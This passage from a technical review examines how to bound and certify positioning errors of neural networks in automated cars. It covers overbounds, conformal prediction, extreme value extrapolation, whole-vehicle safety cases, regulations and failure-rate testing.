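### Calibrated and conservative predictions

Most networks that predict uncertainty are trained to be calibrated, which means that their stated probabilities should match how often errors of each size occur. In *CredibleDFGO* (Qian, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a network assigns a weight to each satellite and is trained so that the position's stated uncertainty fits the actual error. In Mong Kok, a dense high-rise district of Hong Kong, the method reduced the mean horizontal error from 13.77 to 11.68 metres. The negative log-likelihood, which penalises badly stated uncertainty, fell from 40.63 to 6.59.

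A filter benefits from calibrated uncertainties, but a protection level needs conservative ones, because overestimates do not cancel out underestimates. Suppose a network's standard deviations are 10 per cent too small half the time and 10 per cent too large the other half. A bound at 5.73 standard deviations should fail once in 100 million checks. It fails 25 times as often when the standard deviation is too small and hardly ever when it is too large, so overall it fails about 13 times as often as it should.

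Ordinary calibration tests would barely detect this. *Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles* compares camera errors in sun, at night and in snow with regions that should contain 68.3, 95.4 and 99.7 per cent of them. For a single Gaussian error, the last figure corresponds to three standard deviations, far fewer than the 5.73 required for the freeway car.

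### Why bounds must survive addition

Aviation engineers make an error model conservative by replacing the measured distribution with an overbound, a simple distribution whose tails are at least as heavy. Let $F_e(x)$ be the probability that the actual error is below $x$, and $F_{ob}(x)$ the same probability for the overbound. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, give the basic conditions:

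$$F_{ob}(x) \ge F_e(x) \;\text{ where } F_e(x) \le \tfrac12, \qquad F_{ob}(x) \le F_e(x) \;\text{ where } F_e(x) > \tfrac12$$

These conditions apply to the whole distribution, which is stricter than requiring an interval that contains 99 per cent of the errors. The stricter requirement is needed because a position error is a weighted sum of measurement errors, and adding their 99 per cent intervals does not reliably give a 99 per cent interval for the sum. Suppose each of two satellite distances is exact 99 times in 100 and otherwise 10 metres too long. An interval of zero width then contains each error with 99 per cent probability, but contains their sum with a probability of only about 98 per cent.

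Engineers can repair this by dividing the permitted risk among the errors, but the resulting bound is larger than necessary. For example, consider the average of ten independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and a permitted risk of one in 1,000 on one side. If every error gets a tenth of the risk, the bound on the average is 3.72 metres. Combining the error distributions instead gives 0.98 metres, because ten large errors in the same direction are extremely unlikely.

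Gaussian overbounds are convenient because the sum of independent Gaussian errors is also Gaussian. In 2000, DeCleene proved that the sum of the overbounds also covers the sum of the actual errors if all the distributions are symmetric and have a single peak. Errors from reflected satellite signals are not symmetric, since reflections mostly make measured distances too long. A paired overbound therefore uses two Gaussians, one shifted left to cover negative errors and one shifted right to cover positive ones. All these results require independent errors, so correlated errors in the two lane markings would make the bound too small here as well.

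Heavy tails are also a problem, because a single Gaussian wide enough to cover them is much too wide for ordinary errors. Li and colleagues use a Gaussian in the tails and, near the centre, a Cauchy distribution, which has a sharper peak. For simulated symmetric errors, this reduced the vertical protection level by 15 per cent on average compared with a single Gaussian. For real, asymmetric errors, the protection level was 21 and 47 per cent lower than with two older methods. These overbounds still cover all conditions at once, so they cannot narrow when conditions are good, such as when the sun is behind the car.

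### Training a network to produce overbounds

Some researchers have trained networks to predict the error distribution for current conditions, then fitted an overbound to the prediction. *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combines the two steps. Its network outputs the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of an overbound directly, and the training loss includes the overbounding conditions.

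The loss works with quantiles. The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value below which a share $\tau$ of the errors lies, so one error in 100 is below the quantile at 0.01. For negative errors, the network predicts each quantile as

$$\hat q_\tau = \mu_\tau + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{k\tau}{1+\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard bell curve, $k$ is a learned factor between 1 and $1+\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance, set to 0.0025, for the limited number of samples. The overbound uses the smallest of the means $\mu_\tau$, so its own quantile, $b_\tau = \mu + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau/(1+\varepsilon))$, is never to the right of the predicted one. The network then minimises

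$$J = \sum_\tau w_\tau\,\overline{\rho_{t\tau}(y-\hat q_\tau)} \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\tau<1/2}|\hat q_\tau - b_\tau| \;+\; \beta\sum_i \max(\hat q_{\tau_i}-\hat q_{\tau_{i+1}},\,0)$$

The first sum fits the quantiles to the measured errors $y$, and the bar denotes an average over the data. Its penalty, $\rho_\tau(u) = u\,(\tau - 1)$ for negative $u$ and $u\,\tau$ otherwise, weights errors differently on each side of the predicted quantile. At $\tau = 0.01$, an error below the quantile counts 99 times as much as one equally far above it, so the average penalty is lowest when one error in 100 lies below the prediction. The weights $w_\tau = 1/(4\tau(1-\tau))$ emphasise the tails. The second sum pulls the overbound towards the predicted quantiles to keep it from becoming unnecessarily wide. Since this could also distort the quantiles, the factor $t$, slightly below 1, adds a safety margin. The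 third sum keeps the quantiles in order. The procedure for positive errors is the mirror image. As a further precaution, Liu and colleagues train five networks and use the most conservative result on each side.

They tested the method on three kinds of satellite error. The last column compares the width of the protection interval, at a risk of one in 1,000 on each side, with that of an established method, the two-step Gaussian overbound:

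| Error | Data | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|
| Multipath | A car in Hong Kong's urban canyons | 83% |
| Ionospheric delay | 19 Hong Kong stations during geomagnetic storms, over 3 million samples | Over 90% |
| Tropospheric delay | One Hong Kong station in 2022 | 6% |

For multipath, the average upper bound on a single satellite's error fell from 258 to 62 metres. Most of this improvement probably comes from the network's inputs, the satellite's direction and signal strength, because the older method had to use one overbound for all conditions. For the ionosphere, a fairer comparison is with the bounds used in satellite augmentation systems, which also depend on conditions. The learned intervals were about 70 per cent narrower than those bounds. The tropospheric errors already resembled a bell curve, and the gain there was only 6 per cent, even with a variant of the loss designed for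 symmetric errors, which was needed to achieve it.

In all three tests, the learned overbounds covered the measured errors. But Liu and colleagues enforce the conditions at only 100 evenly spaced levels, the lowest of which is about 0.01. The protection intervals in the table are for a probability of one in 1,000, which is ten times smaller than that lowest level, and the freeway car's target is a million times smaller than it.

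Between the enforced levels, the guarantee depends on further assumptions. The actual distribution must be continuous and strictly increasing over a chosen range of levels that stops short of zero. The enforced levels must cover this range with a known maximum spacing $h$, and the quantiles of the actual distribution and the overbound must change no faster than known rates $L_q$ and $L_b$, respectively. The overbound then holds throughout the range if its margin at every enforced level exceeds $(L_q + L_b)\,h$. The theorem gives no guarantee below the range. As an example, a normal distribution's quantile changes at a rate of about 37.5 standard deviations per unit of probability near the level 0.01. If the overbound is normal, the actual distribution has a similar shape, and the spacing is 0.01, the required margin is 0.75 standard deviations.

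$L_q$ must also be known for each set of conditions, and a car rarely meets exactly the same conditions twice. Liu and colleagues checked the multipath results by rescaling every error with its predicted mean and standard deviation, then pooling the rescaled errors. A pooled test can succeed even if the bound fails in one type of street, as long as the bound is loose enough elsewhere.

### Bounds from ranked errors

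Conformal prediction avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Developers run the finished network on $n$ calibration images with known true positions and rank the errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted miss probability $\alpha$, the bound is the error with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration errors and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is the 95th smallest.

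The proof assumes only that the new error and the calibration errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A change in the roads or the weather would break this assumption. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so the probability that it is no larger than the $k$-th calibration error is at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. The proof does not depend on the network's internal structure.

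If $k$ is $n+1$, there is no calibration error of that rank. *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (2026), which applies the method to robots that build a map while locating themselves, handles this case by adding an infinite error to the end of the list. The bound is then infinite too, which satisfies the guarantee but is of no use to a car. For a finite bound, $k$ must be at most $n$:

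$$(n+1)(1-\alpha) \le n \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha\,(n+1) \ge 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

A miss probability of 0.01 requires 99 calibration points, and 10⁻⁷ requires 9,999,999. At 360 independent matches per hour, recording that many would take about 28,000 hours of driving. The freeway car's 10⁻⁸ requires about 100 million points if it applies to each check, and 36 billion if it is an hourly budget that has to cover 360 checks. Gupta and Gao's test set would support a finite bound only for miss probabilities of about one in 4,400 or higher.

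Even the minimum number of calibration points gives a poor bound, because the bound equals the single largest calibration error, which could be very different in another set of drives. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gives the distribution of the actual coverage for a single set. Under that distribution, with the minimum number of points, there is a 37 per cent chance that the true miss probability exceeds $\alpha$ and a 5 per cent chance that it exceeds $3\alpha$.

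Large datasets exist for some errors, but their samples are seldom independent. *CondUQ* (2026) uses a million samples of satellite multipath, which in principle would be enough to support a miss probability of about 10⁻⁶. However, the samples come from fixed reference stations that recorded every ten seconds for one month, so successive samples are strongly correlated. Data from a fixed station also poorly represent the multipath that a car encounters between tall buildings.

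A study of indoor positioning illustrates the scale at which researchers usually work. In *Conformal Prediction for Indoor Positioning with Correctness Coverage Guarantees*, Zhou, Peng and Long (2025) used several neural networks to locate devices in three buildings from Wi-Fi signal strength. They reserved a tenth of their data, about 2,000 points, for calibration. The share of test points inside the predicted sets stayed close to the target for every network. But the smallest nonzero miss probability in their results is 0.052, and 2,000 calibration points could not support one below about 0.0005. The software also apparently did not follow the formula, because at a miss probability of zero the method should return every candidate position, yet the paper lists average sets of 1.8 to 2.9 positions, with sizes that differ between networks.

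Conformal bounds are as hard to add together as other intervals, so they suit the final position error better than the separate measurements that go into it.

### Average coverage and a single kind of road

The conformal guarantee also averages over all driving. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and old concrete with worn markings makes up 1 per cent of the freeway car's driving. The bound could fail on every image from these roads and nowhere else, and the guarantee would still hold. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 per cent of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25. *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation* (2026), on head-worn cameras for augmented reality, warns that a good average can likewise hide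 systematic failures when the camera moves fast.

A person who commutes on old concrete needs conditional coverage, a guarantee that holds for the road the car is on. No method can provide this in a useful form without assumptions about the errors. If conditions vary continuously, the bounds would need infinite average width, because a finite sample cannot rule out a sudden change in the errors at an untested place.

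A weaker guarantee is possible for each kind of road. If a kind of road makes up a share $\delta$ of driving, its miss probability can be at most $\alpha/\delta$, because its misses also count towards the average. With an average of 10⁻⁷, the old concrete could have a miss probability as high as 10⁻⁵. To guarantee 10⁻⁷ on every kind of road with a share of at least 1 per cent, the developers would need an average of 10⁻⁹, which takes about a billion calibration points. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if it has to protect every possible group of that size. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), newer methods either relax the guarantee or improve the results for particular conditions without proving that those results will hold.

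Developers can avoid part of the problem by naming the groups in advance. For example, they could send test cars to old concrete roads and calculate a separate bound for them. Each group would still need ten million points for 10⁻⁷, and the car would have to recognise which group applies. Separate bounds also do not protect against a condition that nobody has named.

### The tail beyond the data

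With fewer points, developers have to extrapolate. Pasche and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events rarer than any in the sample. Above a high threshold $u$, which a share $p_u$ of the errors exceeds, they approximate the tail by

$$P(\text{error} > y) \approx p_u\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{y-u}{s}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $s$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. A negative $\xi$ means that errors have an upper limit, and a positive one means a heavy tail. The formula is justified for a wide range of distributions as the threshold rises, but a real threshold is finite and the fit uses few errors.

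For the freeway car, the bound is very sensitive to $\xi$. Suppose the developers have 10,000 independent calibration errors, 100 of which exceed 0.30 metres, and estimate $s$ at 0.05 metres. At a miss probability of 10⁻⁸, the bound is 0.67 metres if $\xi$ is −0.1, 0.99 metres if it is zero, and 1.79 metres if it is 0.1. Only the first bound is within the alert limit of 0.72 metres. With 100 errors above the threshold, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1, so the developers cannot tell from these data which of the three values is right.

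Because such estimates can be too low, Pasche and colleagues recommend using the upper end of a confidence interval as the bound and dividing the miss probability between the interval and the quantile. In this example, that bound would be far above the alert limit. They apply the method to flood forecasting. A review, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), notes that the method reaches its stated coverage only under certain assumptions and as the sample grows without limit.

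A learned distribution can also fail because the network misclassifies the conditions. In the low-sun example at the start of this section, the position errors are Gaussian and the developers know both standard deviations. But if the network classifies low sun as ordinary light, the car uses a protection level of 0.57 metres while the actual standard deviation is 0.30 metres. The error then exceeds the alert limit of 0.72 metres without an alert in about one of 61 checks. To stay within 10⁻⁸ overall, the network can misclassify at most one in 33,000 low-sun images. The narrower bound is therefore safe only if the developers can show that the network meets this limit.

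Developers could reduce the amount of testing by combining the two routes to an error bound, using a learned overbound for the standard deviation of each measurement and the residual test for rare, gross errors. They could, for example, count any error beyond five predicted standard deviations as a fault, so that the bell curve would have to cover only smaller errors. For the fault probability of 10⁻⁴ in the lane example, they would need about 30,000 independent test cases without such a fault, instead of hundreds of millions. This saving disappears if faults occur together, and a network that fails to recognise low sun is likely to be overconfident about both lane markings at once.

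## Fourth view: assess the whole vehicle, not the positioning component

Supporters of the fourth view want assessors to judge the whole vehicle in traffic, because people get hurt when the car hits something. Even a certified error bound covers only the position estimate. They think a certificate for the positioning system is little evidence of whether the car is safe, because a car can drive safely or dangerously whether or not its position estimate is right.

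Suppose the freeway car's position is off by 1.10 metres, but a separate function watches the painted lines just ahead and steers the car back whenever it gets too close to one. The car stays in its lane, as human drivers do without knowing their coordinates. Now suppose the position is accurate to 5 centimetres, but roadworks have moved the lane since the map was surveyed. The car follows the old lane into the roadworks, even though every certificate for its positioning system is still valid.

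The component standards can miss such hazards. An ISO 26262 analysis starts from the intended function and covers only departures from it, as Werling and colleagues point out. If nobody has specified that the car must slow down for potholes, hitting one at full speed does not count as a malfunction. The same gap exists if the specification requires the car to follow the mapped lane and the lane has since moved.

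### Safety cases for a whole vehicle

This view usually relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe in a stated use. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, gives criteria for judging such arguments and lets developers use any technology. "We're not standardizing the product," said Phil Koopman, who helped to develop it, in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), an unofficial guide by one of the main contributors, most developers will still apply ISO 26262 or a similar standard, with UL 4600 as an umbrella over it.

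The standard requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer and who mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team make the substantive technical assessment. The developer does not have to publish the safety case or show it to outsiders. The standard sets neither pass/fail criteria nor an acceptable level of risk, according to its issuer, Underwriters Laboratories. Two makers could therefore both conform while tolerating very different rates of lane departure. The scope section of the standard, formally titled *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

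ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) covers automated driving at Levels 3 and 4. It supports a layered safety case and includes requirements for defining risk acceptance criteria, validating the vehicle and monitoring it in the field. In one of its example designs, the car adapts its tactical decisions as its capabilities change. The freeway car could, for instance, stop changing lanes and slow down while its protection level was large. ISO has already marked the document for revision.

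Neither document prescribes a layout for the argument. Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, breaks it into claims, arguments and evidence. The method also adds side claims and defeaters, which both matter for positioning. A side claim justifies a step in the reasoning, such as multiplying two failure rates. A defeater is a reason why a claim could be false. Developers must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

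*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* applies the method to vehicles. It starts from the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and replaces this with the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, supported by a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. The argument then divides into 15 stages of development, testing and operation, each with ten parts, for a total of at least 150 subcases. The parts include the people, tools and methods involved and how well the developers have checked them.

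The researchers, one of whom works at the driving-software company Wayve, worked out parts of the argument for Wayve's system. Their evidence is largely documents. Testers' résumés support the claim that suitable people ran the tests, and audit reports support the monitoring procedures. The argument's structure helps an assessor notice missing work, but it follows the development process instead of the hazards, so no branch leads from a position error to a crash. The researchers also acknowledge that their qualitative checks are insufficient for complex evidence.

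### The branch for the freeway car

A branch organised by hazard can be short. The earlier risk allocation permitted 10⁻⁸ misleading positions per hour and assumed that one in 100 would be fatal. At the level of the vehicle, this becomes the claim that wrong positions cause at most 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per hour. The following illustration supports it in four steps, with a "lane guard" as the function that watches the painted lines without using the map:

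| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The position is off by more than 0.72 m, without an alert, at most once in 1,000 hours | Test drives with a reference receiver | The test drives included too little low sun |
| The lane guard misses at most one in 1,000 of the resulting departures | Track tests in which engineers deliberately shift the position | Glare hides the lines from the guard and the network together |
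| At most one in 100 of the missed departures ends in a crash | Simulations with recorded traffic | A concrete barrier stands right beside the lane |
| At most one in 100 of these crashes is fatal | National crash statistics | Crashes at 130 km/h are deadlier than average |

The argument that connects the rows is a multiplication:

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-10}\ \text{fatal crashes per hour}$$

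The positioning system may now fail 100,000 times as often as its component target allows, which makes testing far more practical. About 3,000 hours of representative driving without a failure would support the first row with 95 per cent confidence, whereas a rate of 10⁻⁸ would require 300 million hours. Supporting the second row would take about 3,000 successful trials.

Multiplying the rates is valid only if each rate holds in the situations that remain after the previous rows. The lane guard's miss rate must therefore be one in 1,000 during position errors, which may differ from its miss rate in ordinary driving. Suppose that glare causes one in 100 of the position errors and blinds the guard every time. The guard then misses about 1.1 per cent of the departures instead of 0.1 per cent, so the rate of fatal crashes is 11 times the calculated rate, and track tests in good light would not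 reveal this.

The figure of one in 100 in the third row can also be disputed. The hazard analysis for lane centring assumed that a car leaving its lane hits a rigid obstacle, which would make the figure close to one in one. A maker who relies on one in 100 has to show where the car would go after leaving its lane, on each type of road where it is driven.

### Cars without a position output

The first row assumes that the car calculates a position. NVIDIA describes end-to-end driving as a single model that takes in sensor data and produces the vehicle's trajectory, replacing separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. Wayve's system works this way. If such a model outputs no position estimate, there is no position error to compare with an alert limit or to bound with a protection level.

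An assessor can still measure where the car drives. With a reference receiver and surveyed lane lines, test engineers could find that its path ran 1.10 metres left of the lane centre. But they could not tell from the logs whether the position, the planned path or the steering was wrong, as they could with a modular car. The car also lacks a warning that a modular car can give, which is an alert triggered when the protection level grows, before the wheels reach the line.

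Developers could also train the model to output a position, but the trajectory need not depend on that output. The reported position could be right while the trajectory led out of the lane. A separate monitor that checks the planned trajectory against the lane would be more useful. If the monitor uses a map, it needs its own position estimate, and the alert limit applies to that estimate. If it detects the painted lines directly, as the lane guard does, it needs a bound on its measured distance to them instead.

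It is harder to tell how many cars face this problem, because a system described as "end-to-end" may still use a map. A single network can receive a map and a satellite position as inputs. By the companies' own accounts, Bosch's localization product, NVIDIA's map-matching module and the BMW example architecture of Werling and colleagues all use map-based positioning. Wayve uses a single network for all the driving tasks, but that network could still receive a map as an input. An assessor therefore has to ask about the particular vehicle and software version.

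### What vehicle approval rules require

Regulators have largely taken the whole-vehicle approach. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two texts on automated driving, with the United States, China, Japan and Europe in favour, according to *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. One is a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, a template that each country decides whether to turn into law.

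Both drafts require the maker to show that the automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to a law firm's summary, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The maker needs a safety management system (organised procedures for managing safety) and a documented safety case, which an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews. Validation combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and regulators audit whether the maker's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. After release, the maker has to monitor the vehicles and report significant safety events.

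The session records in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests. Component certificates do not appear in the law firm's summary or in the list of contents in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A maker could still use a positioning engine's certificate as evidence in the safety case.

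As of early December 2026, the UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July as draft Regulation No. 185. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A separate guidance document will partly determine how much evidence a safety case must contain. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) was still a draft after a workshop in the spring, and a restructured version was due in September.

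*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the European Union, and its current consolidated version dates from March 2026. China's representative told the UN working party that the country's national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

The freeway car drives in the United States, where the global text has no direct legal force. In March 2026, NHTSA began work on federal performance requirements for automated driving. US law requires such standards to be objective and to include test procedures that let a manufacturer ensure compliance. A safety case alone fits this requirement poorly. A test of how far the car strays from its lane would fit better, and it would also work for an end-to-end system. But any practical test covers a limited number of scenes, so passing it would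 not show that a dangerous departure happens less than once in 100 million hours.

### How soon crashes would reveal a positioning problem

Critics of the fourth view object that evidence about whole vehicles arrives late and reveals little about rare positioning failures. Werling and colleagues call one version of this problem the "Approval Trap". A company that builds a car first and then tries to prove its safety only by driving it would need a large fleet and many years.

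Suppose 100,000 freeway cars each drive 300 hours a year, 30 million hours in total. If all four claims in the branch above hold, the fleet will have about 30 departures a year that the lane guard misses, one resulting crash every three years and one fatal crash every 330 years. If the guard is ten times worse than claimed, there will be three crashes a year and a fatal one every 33 years. That difference would be hard to detect, because three crashes are easy to overlook among all the others and someone would have to trace each of them to a wrong position.

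Public crash data rarely show which component caused a crash. NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems from mid-June to the end of 2025, but it does not break down that total by component. Crash reports do reveal some defects. By July 2026, the agency's follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls, though only after the cars were on the road.

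In-service monitoring can give much earlier warning if it counts the lane guard's corrections as well as crashes. In the same fleet, the guard should correct about 30,000 departures a year, or 82 a day. If a map update doubled the number of position errors, the maker could see the increase within days. The count would omit departures the guard missed, because the car does not detect them.

Supporters also reply that component targets are partly arbitrary. The freeway car's limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour comes from giving localization a tenth of the automated driver's failure budget. Giving it a fifth would have doubled the permitted rate without making the roads more dangerous. Werling and colleagues add that ISO 21448 remains vague about how to derive such targets from the vehicle's risk criterion. Meeting the positioning target is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the car to be safe.

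This is a good argument against treating the component target as the definition of safety, but a weaker one against measuring components, because the whole-vehicle case also divides the risk among four claims whose limits the maker has chosen. The lane guard would probably also use a neural network to find the painted lines, and someone would have to show that the guard misses at most one departure in 1,000.

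## Can a failure rate be assigned to a network and demonstrated?

The lane guard's permitted miss rate of one in 1,000 and the residual test's fault probability of 10⁻⁴ are both failure probabilities for neural networks. Some safety engineers think such numbers make no sense, because a network does not wear out. Others accept the numbers but doubt that any practical amount of testing could confirm the smallest.

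### Systematic errors that occur at a rate

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) objects to applying methods for random hardware failures to software, whose failures are systematic. Khlaaf concludes that measuring software safety through random failures is infeasible and does not help find design flaws, and that machine learning makes both problems worse.

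In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) similarly argue that the reliability of conventional software is either 1 or 0. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, had already accepted the premise that software is either correct or incorrect. But its surroundings supply a varying sequence of inputs, some of which trigger errors, so the errors occur at unpredictable times. If the software processes $K$ inputs per hour and each triggers a failure with probability $p$, the probability of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

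$$1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-Kpt}$$

A hardware part with a constant failure rate of $Kp$ follows the same formula.

Pai defines $p$ for a trained network:

$$p = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network $f$ gives a wrong answer for input $x$ and 0 if the answer is right, and $\Pr(x)$ is the probability of meeting that input. The first factor is deterministic after training, so the errors are systematic, as Khlaaf maintains. The second factor depends on the roads, the weather and the light, and weighting the errors by it gives a failure rate.

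The illustrative limits for the freeway network allowed a large error in one match in 1,000 in low sun and one in 100,000 in clear daylight. If the network performs exactly at its limits, a typical driver, who spends 2 per cent of the time in low sun, gets a large error about once every 62 hours. A commuter who spends 20 per cent of the time in low sun, and correspondingly less in clear daylight, gets one about every 12 hours with the same weights. A failure rate is therefore meaningful only if it is stated with the version of the weights, the camera and its mounting, the mix of driving conditions, the accuracy of the starting positions, and the size of error that counts as a failure.

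The two sides disagree less than their papers suggest. In a mailing-list exchange, Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, offered to speak of the reliability of a "(software, environment) pair" after Tudor agreed that the environment is almost certainly random. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-year example a textbook sampling mistake, because the test has to sample all the dates on which the program will run. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, similarly argues that the examples break the conditions of the statistical model they are meant to discredit. The freeway car's developers would make the same mistake if they tested only in summer and claimed the result for the whole year.

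Khlaaf is still right that a failure rate neither identifies a flaw nor removes it. But Khlaaf does not reject probabilities altogether, and the paper's example of a language-model hazard includes a likelihood range. In BMW's framework, Werling and colleagues rely on development processes to guard against programming faults because they see no broadly accepted statistical method for validating software reliability. For perception failures in the same car, they assign rates and measure them.

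### From a system budget to a miss rate per image

Pai also derives a network's requirements from the failure budget of the system around it, using the example of an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The pilots watch for signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. It assumed an average of two signs per flight, which halves the budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

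The camera has to recognise a sign from 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 while it brakes, which leaves about 1.2 seconds for detection. In this window the network examines 12 images, and conventional software confirms the sign if the network has found it in at least six. A warning is therefore missing if the network fails on seven or more. If each image is an independent trial with miss probability $p$, the probability of a missing warning is

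$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

This sum equals the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when $p$ is 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would thus be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

To check the requirement, the developers need to know the miss rate to within 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124. Pai uses an inequality that holds for any distribution of the inputs to calculate that 26,393 independent test images would keep the risk of a larger error below one in 1,000. Requirements on this scale are testable, but Pai notes that they are somewhat optimistic because the method does not yet cover false detections.

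### Why successive images are not independent trials

The 12 images show the same sign in the same light within little more than a second. Suppose glare hides the sign in all 12 images during one taxi operation in 100, and the network misses the sign in 9 per cent of all other images. Its average miss rate is still about 10 per cent, as required, but the system misses at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the budget.

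Pai acknowledges the dependence and uses the formula only to set requirements, which developers must verify on realistic image sequences. Pai also argues that a network verified against all the requirements will meet the budget. The glare example shows that this holds only if developers verify the requirement for whole taxi operations, not just the one for single images. Confirming a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per operation with 95 per cent confidence takes about 15,000 operations without a missed sign, each with its own light and weather.

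For the freeway car, too, the danger is a run of errors. If a false position moves the car sideways at 0.4 metres per second and the camera delivers ten images per second, one bad image moves the car 4 centimetres, and 22 in a row move it to the lane line. If images failed independently once in 1,000, the probability of such a run would be 10⁻⁶⁶, which is far too small to believe, because low sun can easily spoil 22 consecutive images.

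*The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception, addresses this gap between single images and hazardous sequences. In one example, repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle lead to a wrong speed estimate and a dangerous left turn. The proposed safety case uses a separate expression to bound the probability of each hazardous sequence from the probabilities of error patterns in single frames. The expression may differ between conditions such as glare and rain, and developers must justify it for each one.

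### How many hours without a failure

Suppose the freeway car's positioning system has driven for $T$ hours without giving a misleading position. If its true failure rate is $\lambda$, the probability of such a clean record is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The usual 95 per cent limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

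A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour therefore requires 3 × 10⁸ hours. A single failure raises the factor from 3.0 to 4.7, so the team would need 470 million hours instead. The following table converts failure-free hours into calendar time for 100 test cars that drive day and night, and for a fleet of 100,000 customer cars that each drive 300 hours a year:

| Rate to show, per hour | Hours without a failure | 100 test cars | 100,000 customer cars |
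|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 30 hours | Under an hour |
| 10⁻⁶ (supervised car) | 3 million | 3.4 years | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁸ (driverless car) | 300 million | 340 years | 10 years |

The last column is too optimistic. Customer cars carry no reference receiver, and a misleading position is by definition an error that the car has not detected, so most failures would go unrecorded. The software would also have to stay the same for the whole period. As Daniels and Tudor point out, any change restarts the count unless the developers can show that the change does not matter.

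Counting images instead of hours does not lower the limit on the failure rate. In 300 hours, a test car that takes ten images per second collects 10.8 million of them. If none shows a failure, and the images are independent, the limit is 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per image. But the car processes 36,000 images per hour, so the limit per hour is 0.01, the same as $3/T$ gives. Multiplying the limit per image by the 360 independent matches per hour assumed earlier would be a mistake, because the result, 10⁻⁴ per hour, is a hundred times too low. Even the hours are independent only if they cover different roads and conditions, which 300 hours on one commute do not.

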